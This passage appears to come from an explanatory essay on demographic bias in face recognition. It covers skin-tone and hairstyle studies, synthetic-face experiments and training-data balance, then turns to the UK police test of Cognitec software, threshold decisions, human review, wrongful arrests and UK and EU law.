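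Sirotin, who worked on the study, said that people with lighter faces got higher mated scores, that the size of this effect depended on which system took the photograph, and that skin lightness predicted the scores better than race did. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) reports that the researchers measured lightness against the grey background of a controlled photograph. It also reports that darker skin was associated with longer capture times.

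The experiment is strong evidence that cameras contribute to the gap. The algorithm may also contribute, because one that handled dark images better would have lost less accuracy on the worse camera systems. The experiment also measured scores rather than missed matches. Darker-skinned people were at a disadvantage here, whereas in MORPH white women's mated pairs scored lower. NIST's results for missed matches showed a similar reversal between the mugshots and the lower-quality border photographs.

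*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and Tipton, 2021) compared estimates of skin lightness from photographs with readings from an instrument made for measuring skin. The estimates varied, and only tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings reduced the variation. The paper also used a model to show that noisy estimates can make race look like a cause when the real cause is lightness.

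The reason is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose scores depend only on true lightness, and two groups' average scores differ by D as a result. A researcher compares people from the two groups with the same estimated lightness. The gap that remains is

remaining gap = D × (variance of the noise) / (variance of true lightness within a group + variance of the noise)

If the measurement noise varies as much as true lightness does, half of the gap remains, and the researcher may attribute that remainder to race. The same problem affects every study that adjusts for an imperfectly measured condition. A gap that remains after the adjustment could come from the algorithm, an unmeasured condition, or a poorly measured one.

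### An experiment with synthetic faces

Nobody can photograph the same person as a member of two races. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tried to get around this by generating artificial faces:

1. They produced 1,000 random starting faces with a neural face generator. To find out how to change race and sex, they had software label 100,000 other generated faces, then found the directions in the generator's internal space that separated the labels.
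2. They moved each starting face along these directions to create six versions of it, which were male and female versions of a white, a Black and an East Asian face. After removing unrealistic and near-duplicate faces, they kept 100 starting faces, giving 600 "prototypes".
3. They varied the pose, lighting, apparent age and expression of each prototype in the same way, one at a time, for a total of 10,200 images.
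4. They formed 48,000 pairs. In 12,000 of them, both images came from the same prototype, and in 36,000 they came from different prototypes of the same race and sex.
5. They collected 555,000 human judgements. For each pair, nine people rated how likely it was that both images showed the same person. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and used the average of the other five to decide whether the pair counted as mated.
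6. They removed pairs with images that people found too unrealistic, then tested three research networks on the rest.

Changing race altered both images in a pair. This answers the earlier objection to causal tests of face recognition, that changing someone's racial features makes the face look like a different person. The Black version of a face can look like a different person from the white version, as long as the two images of the Black version still look like one person.

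The results by group depended on which condition varied within the pairs:

| What varied | Network 1 (SphereFace) | Network 2 (ArcFace, trained on MS1MV3) | Network 3 (ArcFace, trained on Glint360k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Clear racial gaps | Clear racial gaps | Clear racial gaps, with Black women much worse off |
| Lighting | Fairly even | Worse for Black and East Asian women | Fairly even |
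| Expression | Best for white men | Best for white men | Best for white men |
| Age | Better for white people, worst for Black men | Worst for Black men | Worst for Black men |

Liang and colleagues concluded that all three networks had the lowest errors for white men and women. Gaps between the sexes were less consistent. Since the poses and lighting were the same for every group, differences in those conditions can't explain the racial gaps.

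Other features of the artificial faces might affect the measured gap. The researchers acknowledge that changing one attribute in the generator can change others or create visible faults. A generator trained on fewer Black faces might also produce less varied ones, which would make different people in that group harder to tell apart. The experiment would then measure the generator's weakness as well as the recognition networks'.

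Human judgement is also an imperfect substitute for true identity. Each group started with about 2,000 pairs intended to show one person and 6,000 intended to show two. If judges wrongly marked 1% of the 6,000 as the same person, they would add 60 pairs to the mated set. An algorithm that made no errors would reject all 60 and so have a measured FNMR of about 2.9%. If judges wrongly marked 2% in another group, the measured FNMR there would be about 5.7%. A one-point difference in the judges' error rate could therefore appear as a gap of almost three points in the algorithm's FNMR.

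The researchers found no differences between groups in the judges' ratings, but they could not make sure that the judges came from different parts of the world, and people tend to be better at recognising faces of their own group. The experiment is good evidence that these three networks respond differently to the racial features the generator produces, but weaker evidence of how large the gaps would be for real people.

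### Balancing the training data

The usual explanation for a gap in the algorithm itself is that developers trained it on too few images of the disadvantaged group. Vítor Albiero and colleagues tested this for sex by training networks on sets of the same size with different proportions of women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* gives the share of mated pairs accepted at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, from which these FNMRs for the MORPH mugshots follow:

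| Women's share of training images | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 5.2% |

When the network was trained on equal numbers of women and men, the share of matches it missed was still more than three times as high for white women as for white men, and more than five times as high for Black women as for Black men. The overview correctly concludes that there is no empirical support for the idea that balanced training data equalises accuracy. But the table also shows that the training data matter a great deal, since training only on women reversed the gap.

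Of the proportions tested, training on 75% women gave the smallest gap between the sexes. For white people, however, the gap shrank mostly because the network got worse at recognizing men. Going from 50% to 75% women lowered the false non-match rate (FNMR) by 0.1 percentage points for white women and raised it by 0.7 for white men. Balancing can also reduce accuracy if developers discard images to do it. In one comparison, removing men's images until the numbers were equal raised the FNMR from 0.6% to 0.9% for white women and from 0.2% to 0.4% for white men. With an older training method, the balanced sets gave better results for both sexes, so no single proportion is best for every network.

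The networks trained on balanced data did not do consistently better in the hairstyle study either. After Bhatta and colleagues matched for hair, their sex-balanced network had a smaller gap than ArcFace in non-mated scores but a larger one in mated scores.

The evidence on race is thinner and less consistent. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, found that training an older kind of algorithm only on one racial or age group improved its accuracy for that group. But in the MORPH comparison of Black and white people described earlier, one network separated mated from non-mated pairs slightly better for African Americans. Its training set had five or six white images for every Black one, according to Biometric Update's *Report indicates facial biometric accuracy improving but image quality could help further*. Atzori and colleagues tested networks that had all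 been trained on a collection roughly balanced by sex and ethnicity, and the error rates still differed between groups.

One likely reason is that equal numbers of images don't contain equal amounts of information. If women's images show less of the face, a training set with equal numbers of men's and women's images still shows less of women's faces. The same could apply to a group whose training photographs are darker, less sharp or less varied.

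Knowing the effect of the training data wouldn't settle whether a gap is bias. Unbalanced data may explain why an algorithm fails more often for a group, but it still fails more often. If a gap remains after training on balanced data, the developer may be able to reduce it in some other way.

### What a causal definition has to specify

Matching, changing the camera and generating faces are all attempts to apply the causal criterion, which involves changing only a person's group. Most of the difficulty is in keeping everything else the same.

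This is the objection described earlier, that nobody can change race or sex without changing something else. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, made the argument about race in 2019, and she and Lily Hu made a similar one about sex in 2020.

In the experiment with synthetic faces, "race" means a direction in the generator's internal space, which Liang and colleagues found using another program's labels. Moving a face along that direction can change skin colour, the shape of features and hair at once. They also tried removing the hair and found similar trends. If the results had changed, researchers would have had to decide whether hair was a nuisance to remove or part of what they were testing.

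The experiment seems useful even if it doesn't isolate race. It shows that changing this set of features raises the error rate, and a developer can act on that without deciding what race is. But the conclusion should then be about those features, and a claim of racial bias needs a further argument that they are the relevant ones.

A more practical problem arises when group membership affects the photographic conditions, as in the earlier example of a camera that exposes dark skin badly. Comparing only equally exposed images removes the resulting errors. That is sensible if the darker-skinned group's photographs happened to come from a badly lit office, because the exposure then has nothing to do with skin. But if the camera is at fault, the comparison removes the process that makes the system fail for dark-skinned people. Error rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the researcher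 has to find out how the photographs were taken.

An invented airport illustrates the choice. Its algorithm has these FNMRs:

| | Well exposed | Underexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (light skin) | 1% | 11% |
| Group B (dark skin) | 2% | 12% |

In the main hall, the camera underexposes 2% of group A and 30% of group B. In a second, dimmer hall, it underexposes 60% of group B. Everybody in group A uses the main hall, but the airport sends half of group B to the dimmer one. The size of the gap now depends on what the tester holds fixed:

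| Held fixed | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (2% underexposed in both groups) | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.0 point |
| Hall (everybody in the main hall) | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.8 points |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 6.5% | 5.3 points |

All three gaps are correct, but they measure different things. The 1.0-point gap is the difference in the algorithm's performance between groups when faces are equally exposed, which its developer needs to know. The 3.8-point gap describes the camera and algorithm together, so it matters to whoever buys the system. The 5.3-point gap is what passengers experience, and it includes the effect of the airport's decision about who goes to which hall. A causal definition of bias therefore has to state which causal paths between group membership and errors it counts as bias. Otherwise, the developer can correctly calculate a bias of 1.0 point while a passenger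 correctly calculates one of 5.3 points.

More than one party can also be responsible for the same part of the gap. If the developer improved the algorithm so that underexposure added 2 points to the FNMR instead of 10, the gap in the main hall would fall from 3.8 points to about 1.6 with the same camera. A better camera could reduce the gap by a similar amount without any change to the algorithm. The gap therefore results from both the algorithm and the photographs.

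Hair raises the same issue. An early version of the work on visible face area, by Albiero and Bowyer (2020), is titled *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are*. The later paper by Albiero and colleagues is more careful, acknowledging that some people will consider the causes irrelevant and call the technology sexist because its accuracy is unequal, while others will blame social conventions and biology.

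The answer "no" in the title requires a definition of bias that excludes differences in accuracy caused by hairstyles. That definition makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the network handles equally visible faces equally well. It is less useful to an employer choosing a system for the office door, which must recognize women whatever their hairstyles. Albiero and colleagues suggest training networks to cope with less visible skin, so developers may be able to reduce the effect of hairstyles too.

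Beards are a harder case because facial hair makes male strangers easier to tell apart. Removing bearded men from the test narrows the gap between the sexes by removing an advantage that many men really have. Women at a border gate still face a higher risk of a false match than men, even if the matched test shows almost no difference.

An operator can measure the gap that people will experience by testing the complete system in its intended setting. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) recommend such tests, with demographically varied volunteers, before a system goes into use. One test doesn't identify the cause of a gap, but the operator can repeat it with one thing changed. If the airport sent the same volunteers through both halls, it would learn how much the lighting matters. It could then run a second algorithm on the saved photographs to learn how much of the remaining gap a different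 product could remove.

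## From error rates to consequences in police searches

Even a test of the complete system produces only an error rate. In a police search, a false candidate has to pass several more stages before it leads to a wrongful arrest. If each faulty search returns one false candidate, then for any group

wrongful arrests = searches for people not in the gallery × FPIR × share of false candidates that reviewers accept × share of accepted candidates whom police arrest

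Suppose police run 10,000 such searches in each of two groups, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 1% in group A and 5% in group B. The searches return 100 false candidates in group A and 500 in group B. If reviewers accept a tenth of these candidates and police arrest a fifth of those accepted, police wrongly arrest 2 people in group A and 10 in group B. If reviewers accepted only 2% of the false candidates in group B, police would wrongly arrest 2 people in each group. But if the FPIR were 1% and reviewers accepted a tenth of false candidates in both groups, police would still wrongly arrest 2 people in group A and 10 in group B if they ran five times as many searches in group B. A claim about harm therefore needs the number of searches, the FPIR, the reviewers' acceptance rate and the arrest rate for each group. A claim about discrimination also needs a reason to think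 the difference is unjustified.

### The size and make-up of the gallery

If the comparisons are independent, a search against 10,000 stored faces returns a false candidate about 1% of the time at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, and about 5% of the time at an FMR of 5 in a million. The UK's national police database holds about 19 million custody photographs. A search of that many faces at an FMR of 1 in a million would return about 19 false candidates on average, so police need either a much stricter threshold or people to sort through the results.

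The mixture of people in the gallery matters as well as its size. Take the same two FMRs, 1 in a million for group A and 5 in a million for group B, and assume that false matches occur only within a group. With 10,000 faces in the gallery, the FPIRs are:

| Faces from group A | Faces from group B | FPIR, group A | FPIR, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2 |
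| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 20 |

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) named this the watchlist imbalance effect in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*. They derived a way to predict it from one-to-one error rates and the composition of the gallery, then ran searches on MORPH mugshots with different proportions of women and men. These proportions had a very large effect on the gap between the sexes in searches, even where the gap in one-to-one comparison was less pronounced.

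Equal error rates don't guarantee equal burdens. If a street camera wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 passers-by in both groups, someone who passes it ten times a year has a 0.1% chance of a false alert that year, and someone who passes it fifty times has a 0.5% chance. A police force that puts its cameras mainly in one group's neighbourhoods creates that difference even when the software's error rates are equal.

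When police search for an unknown suspect in old photographs, the person at risk is somebody in the gallery. For a stored person in group g, the expected number of false matches is

searches for people in g × FMR of g

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the gallery, but who is in the gallery affects how many false matches each group receives. Suppose police run 100,000 searches a year in each group, and the FMR is 1 in a million in both. Each person in the gallery can then expect 0.1 false matches a year. If police hold photographs of 4% of group A and 12% of group B, group A can expect 400 false matches a year per 100,000 members and group B can expect 1,200, three times as many despite the equal FMR.

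### Blurred and low-resolution photographs

Custody photographs are sharp, but the image of a suspect often comes from a security camera or a doorbell. Bhatta and colleagues, who did the earlier work on hairstyles, simulated this difference in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023). They blurred the search photograph or reduced its resolution, and kept the gallery at the quality of official identity photographs. Either change could greatly increase false positive identifications. With these degraded photographs, the gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between African Americans and white people.

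They also found that the differences between groups in one-to-many searches did not entirely match those in one-to-one comparison. A police force therefore can't assume that a gap measured on good photographs will be the same size, or even that the groups will rank in the same order, on the images its officers submit.

### The test of the UK's national system

Police across the UK search the national database with software from Cognitec. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The ministry commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, which describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

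The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had stated their own ethnicity and gender. It searched these against a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. This balance removes the effect of an uneven gallery. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people in the gallery.

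The percentages of searches that returned a false candidate were:

| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

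News reports quoted a figure of 9.9% for Black women, which is the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80. It is about a hundred times the rate for white women, but that ratio is unreliable. The test included 82 white women and ran about ten searches per volunteer, so their rate of 0.1% represents roughly one false candidate. The rate for Black women is much better established, with a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 15%.

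Lowering the threshold to 0.75 and then 0.70 reduces the ratio between Black and white women to 12 and then 5, but widens the difference from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the combined figure of 5.5% for Black people is not representative of either men or women.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the gallery and 1% of the Asian men. As with visa fraud, a missed match may help a suspect, but it can also leave a missing person unidentified.

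The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons and considered a correction unnecessary. The gap between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) would remain statistically significant after a correction. The overall gap in false positives between women and men (p = 0.025) would not remain significant under the simplest correction for the six comparisons of false positive rates, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

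None of these rates carries over directly to the national database, which is about a hundred times larger and far from balanced. If the database had the same mixture of people as the arrest figures that the laboratory quotes, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women and 2.5 million of white women. A rough calculation, assuming independent comparisons, false matches only within each group and a threshold of 0.80, then gives FPIRs of about 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. The ratio would fall from about a hundred to six, but both groups would have far more false candidates than in the test. The figure for white women is still based on that one search, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

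### Who appears on the candidate list

The laboratory also asked which stored people the software wrongly returns, since they are the ones whom a false match can affect. It reweighted its results to imitate searches for people with the same ethnicity and gender as those whom police arrest:

| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
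|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the demographic mix of the search photographs can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the raw shares, because Black women made up 37% of false top candidates when searches were spread evenly over the six groups and 9% here. But 9% is still about nine times their share of the searches, so the algorithm still contributes to the disparity. The balanced gallery also inflates the shares of the smaller groups.

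The threshold makes the list less equal but helps everybody. At 0.70, only 13% of searches for somebody outside the gallery return a false candidate, while without a threshold all of them do. False top candidates per 100 searches fall from about 4 to 1.2 for Black women and from 47 to 3.8 for white men. The threshold makes the system worse if it is judged by the ratio between groups, but that seems a poor reason to remove it.

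### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, over a year before publication. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

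Whether that was a good reason depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which the two percentages can't show. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and the photographs were as good as the laboratory's. At that threshold in the laboratory, the software returned 92% of the people in the gallery and no false candidates, so a 14% return rate would mean that about 15% of searches were for somebody in the database. Nearly all of the other leads at the lower threshold would have been false. Real search photographs are worse, so suspects score lower and some of the lost leads must have been correct. The police could have found out how many by checking which of the dropped candidates investigators later confirmed.

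The council's lead for the database told DESIblitz that the reversal "was not taken lightly" and that reissued training and guidance protected the public from the bias. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office does say that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps are large. The Home Office says these gaps arise "in a limited set of circumstances", but it is describing the setting that police ordinarily use.

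Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, heard of it more than a year later, in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO called it "historical bias", though police were still using the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version in use dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the product several times since.

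### Which criterion each body applied

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published its review of these searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page from a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some officers had searched with blurred photographs or ones containing several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not be in the gallery could be falsely matched.

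A week earlier, on 4 November, the government had announced plans for a new law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a police force, and independent testing "against bias or discrimination of age, gender or race". It describes a replacement algorithm as "without bias" but doesn't specify what a biased algorithm would have done.

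The ministry had been more exact in its 2025 summary, which said that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Unlike the ministry's later statements, this is a result that a laboratory could have measured, and it depends on the threshold and the size of the test. A spokesperson then told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", without mentioning settings, and the 2026 announcement mentioned neither settings nor statistical significance.

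The bodies involved seem to have used different criteria:

| Body | Position | Criterion it implies |
|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory | A system is equitable if the groups' results don't differ, don't differ significantly, or differ without consequence for the people concerned | Equal error rates, with an exception for harmless gaps |
| Police chiefs | The higher threshold reduced bias but cost too many leads | No unjustified disadvantage, with lost leads as the justification |
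| Home Office | The new algorithm has settings with no significant variation | Equal error rates, as far as a test can detect |
| Inspectorate | The algorithm wrongly flags ethnic minorities more often | Equal false positive rates |

The laboratory's second condition is too generous for a test of this size. At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women and men. The laboratory considered this variation too small to assess as significant, so the system would count as equitable at that threshold. With a smaller test, it would have counted as equitable at more settings.

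Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that Essex Police paused its live cameras after researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. "Identify" could refer to correct or incorrect alerts. If the alerts are correct, white people on the watch list are more likely to walk past unnoticed, and this inequality calls for a different remedy from a gap in false alerts.

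### What human review can correct

The Home Office's main answer to the gap is that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the operator's choice, and police treat the result as intelligence that needs support from other evidence.

Human review reduces the number of errors but not necessarily the relative gap between groups. If reviewers reject 90% of false candidates in both groups, 100 in group A and 500 in group B become 10 and 50, and the ratio is still five. The ratio shrinks only if reviewers reject a larger share of the false candidates in group B, the worse-served group. They may instead reject a smaller share, since people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of other races. If they rejected 90% in group A and 80% in group B, the ratio would double to ten.

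Checking the software's candidate list for the suspect is also harder than comparing two random strangers, because the list contains the people in a large gallery who look most like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists of adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better, so selection and training can help, though experience alone apparently does not.

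A second reviewer adds less protection if she knows what the first one decided. If two independent reviewers each accept 10% of false candidates, they would both accept only 1%, but if the second always defers to the first, the figure stays at 10%. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, found that telling volunteers about an earlier decision shifted their ratings of how similar two faces were. This happened whether they believed the decision came from a computer or a person.

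The inspectorate found that practice fell short of the policy. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know a match was intelligence and not evidence, some did too little to corroborate it, and in a few cases officers relied on it so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

### Wrongful arrests and the missing denominator

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage who, Choudhury said, looked ten years younger. Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".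 Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force denied racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves.

The force's two statements are compatible if "bias" refers to the software's error rates and "profiling" to the officers' motives. But they leave out the possibility that matters most to Choudhury, which is that a known gap in the software put him at greater risk and the officers' check didn't remove that risk. One arrest can't establish this, since the software also makes errors on white men, but the laboratory's FPIR of 5.3% for Asian men at a threshold of 0.80, compared with zero for white men, makes it more plausible.

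The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition as of March 2026. These cases show that human review does not always stop a false match from leading to an arrest. They are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police ran or how many involved each demographic group.

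A hypothetical example shows why a group's share of searches matters. Suppose six of nine wrongly arrested people belong to group B, and the system is equally accurate for everyone. If group B accounts for 13% of searches, a list with at least six of its members would come up about once in 3,500 times. If it accounts for 60%, such a list would come up about half the time. The list is therefore strong evidence of unequal error rates in the first case but no evidence of them in the second. There may still be an injustice in the second case, but it would be in whom the police search for.

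Cases can also go unnoticed because people often don't learn what led police to them. Choudhury found out about the software a week later, after he had filed a complaint. Wilding and Boffey cite police documents in which forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches as of November 2025, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that there were none. The government was right to ask the inspectorate whether the bias had affected anyone, but answering that would require records that link each search to its outcome and to the person's demographic group.

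Better counts are available for London's live facial recognition cameras. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Those figures imply that the cameras scanned over three million faces and that about one alert in 200 was wrong. Ten false alerts are too few to compare groups precisely, and any comparison would require knowing how many people in each group walked past the cameras.

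### What the law adds

In the leading British case, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition cameras. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020, partly because the force had breached the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had breached it because it had never tried to find out, directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an "unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex". A police witness had analysed the alerts, but the force automatically deleted the data of everyone who didn't trigger one, so nobody could calculate each group's false alert rate.

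The court held that the force had to investigate whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was. It also held that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse a failure to investigate, and that having a human check each match did not satisfy the duty. The judgment does not define bias. The word "unacceptable" implies that some bias could be acceptable, but the judgment gives no error rate, ratio or threshold at which bias becomes unacceptable.

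By that standard, the Home Office did well to commission a test. The duty to have due regard to the results governs how a public body makes a decision but doesn't dictate the outcome, so lowering the threshold again was not automatically a breach. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of police face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument, unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

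The Equality Act's ban on indirect discrimination comes closer to a criterion. It applies when a practice puts people who share a characteristic such as race or sex at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This test resembles the criterion of no unjustified disadvantage in use. A gap in FPIR can be evidence of the disadvantage, and the police's lost leads would bear on proportionality. Choudhury's claim against Thames Valley Police includes an alleged breach of the Act, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, so a court may have to weigh such evidence. The planned legislation could set a more specific standard, but the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) notes that the government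 has not yet explained how national technical standards will emerge or who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers who train high-risk systems, which include most remote biometric identification, to examine their training, validation and testing data for "possible biases". The duty covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act's definitions do not include bias, so Article 10 identifies biases by their consequences and gives no way to recognise one in the data. A developer could read it as requiring equal numbers of images from each group, although networks trained on balanced data can still have large performance gaps between groups.

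Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes "automation bias" as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It also requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. Police are exempt from this requirement where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.
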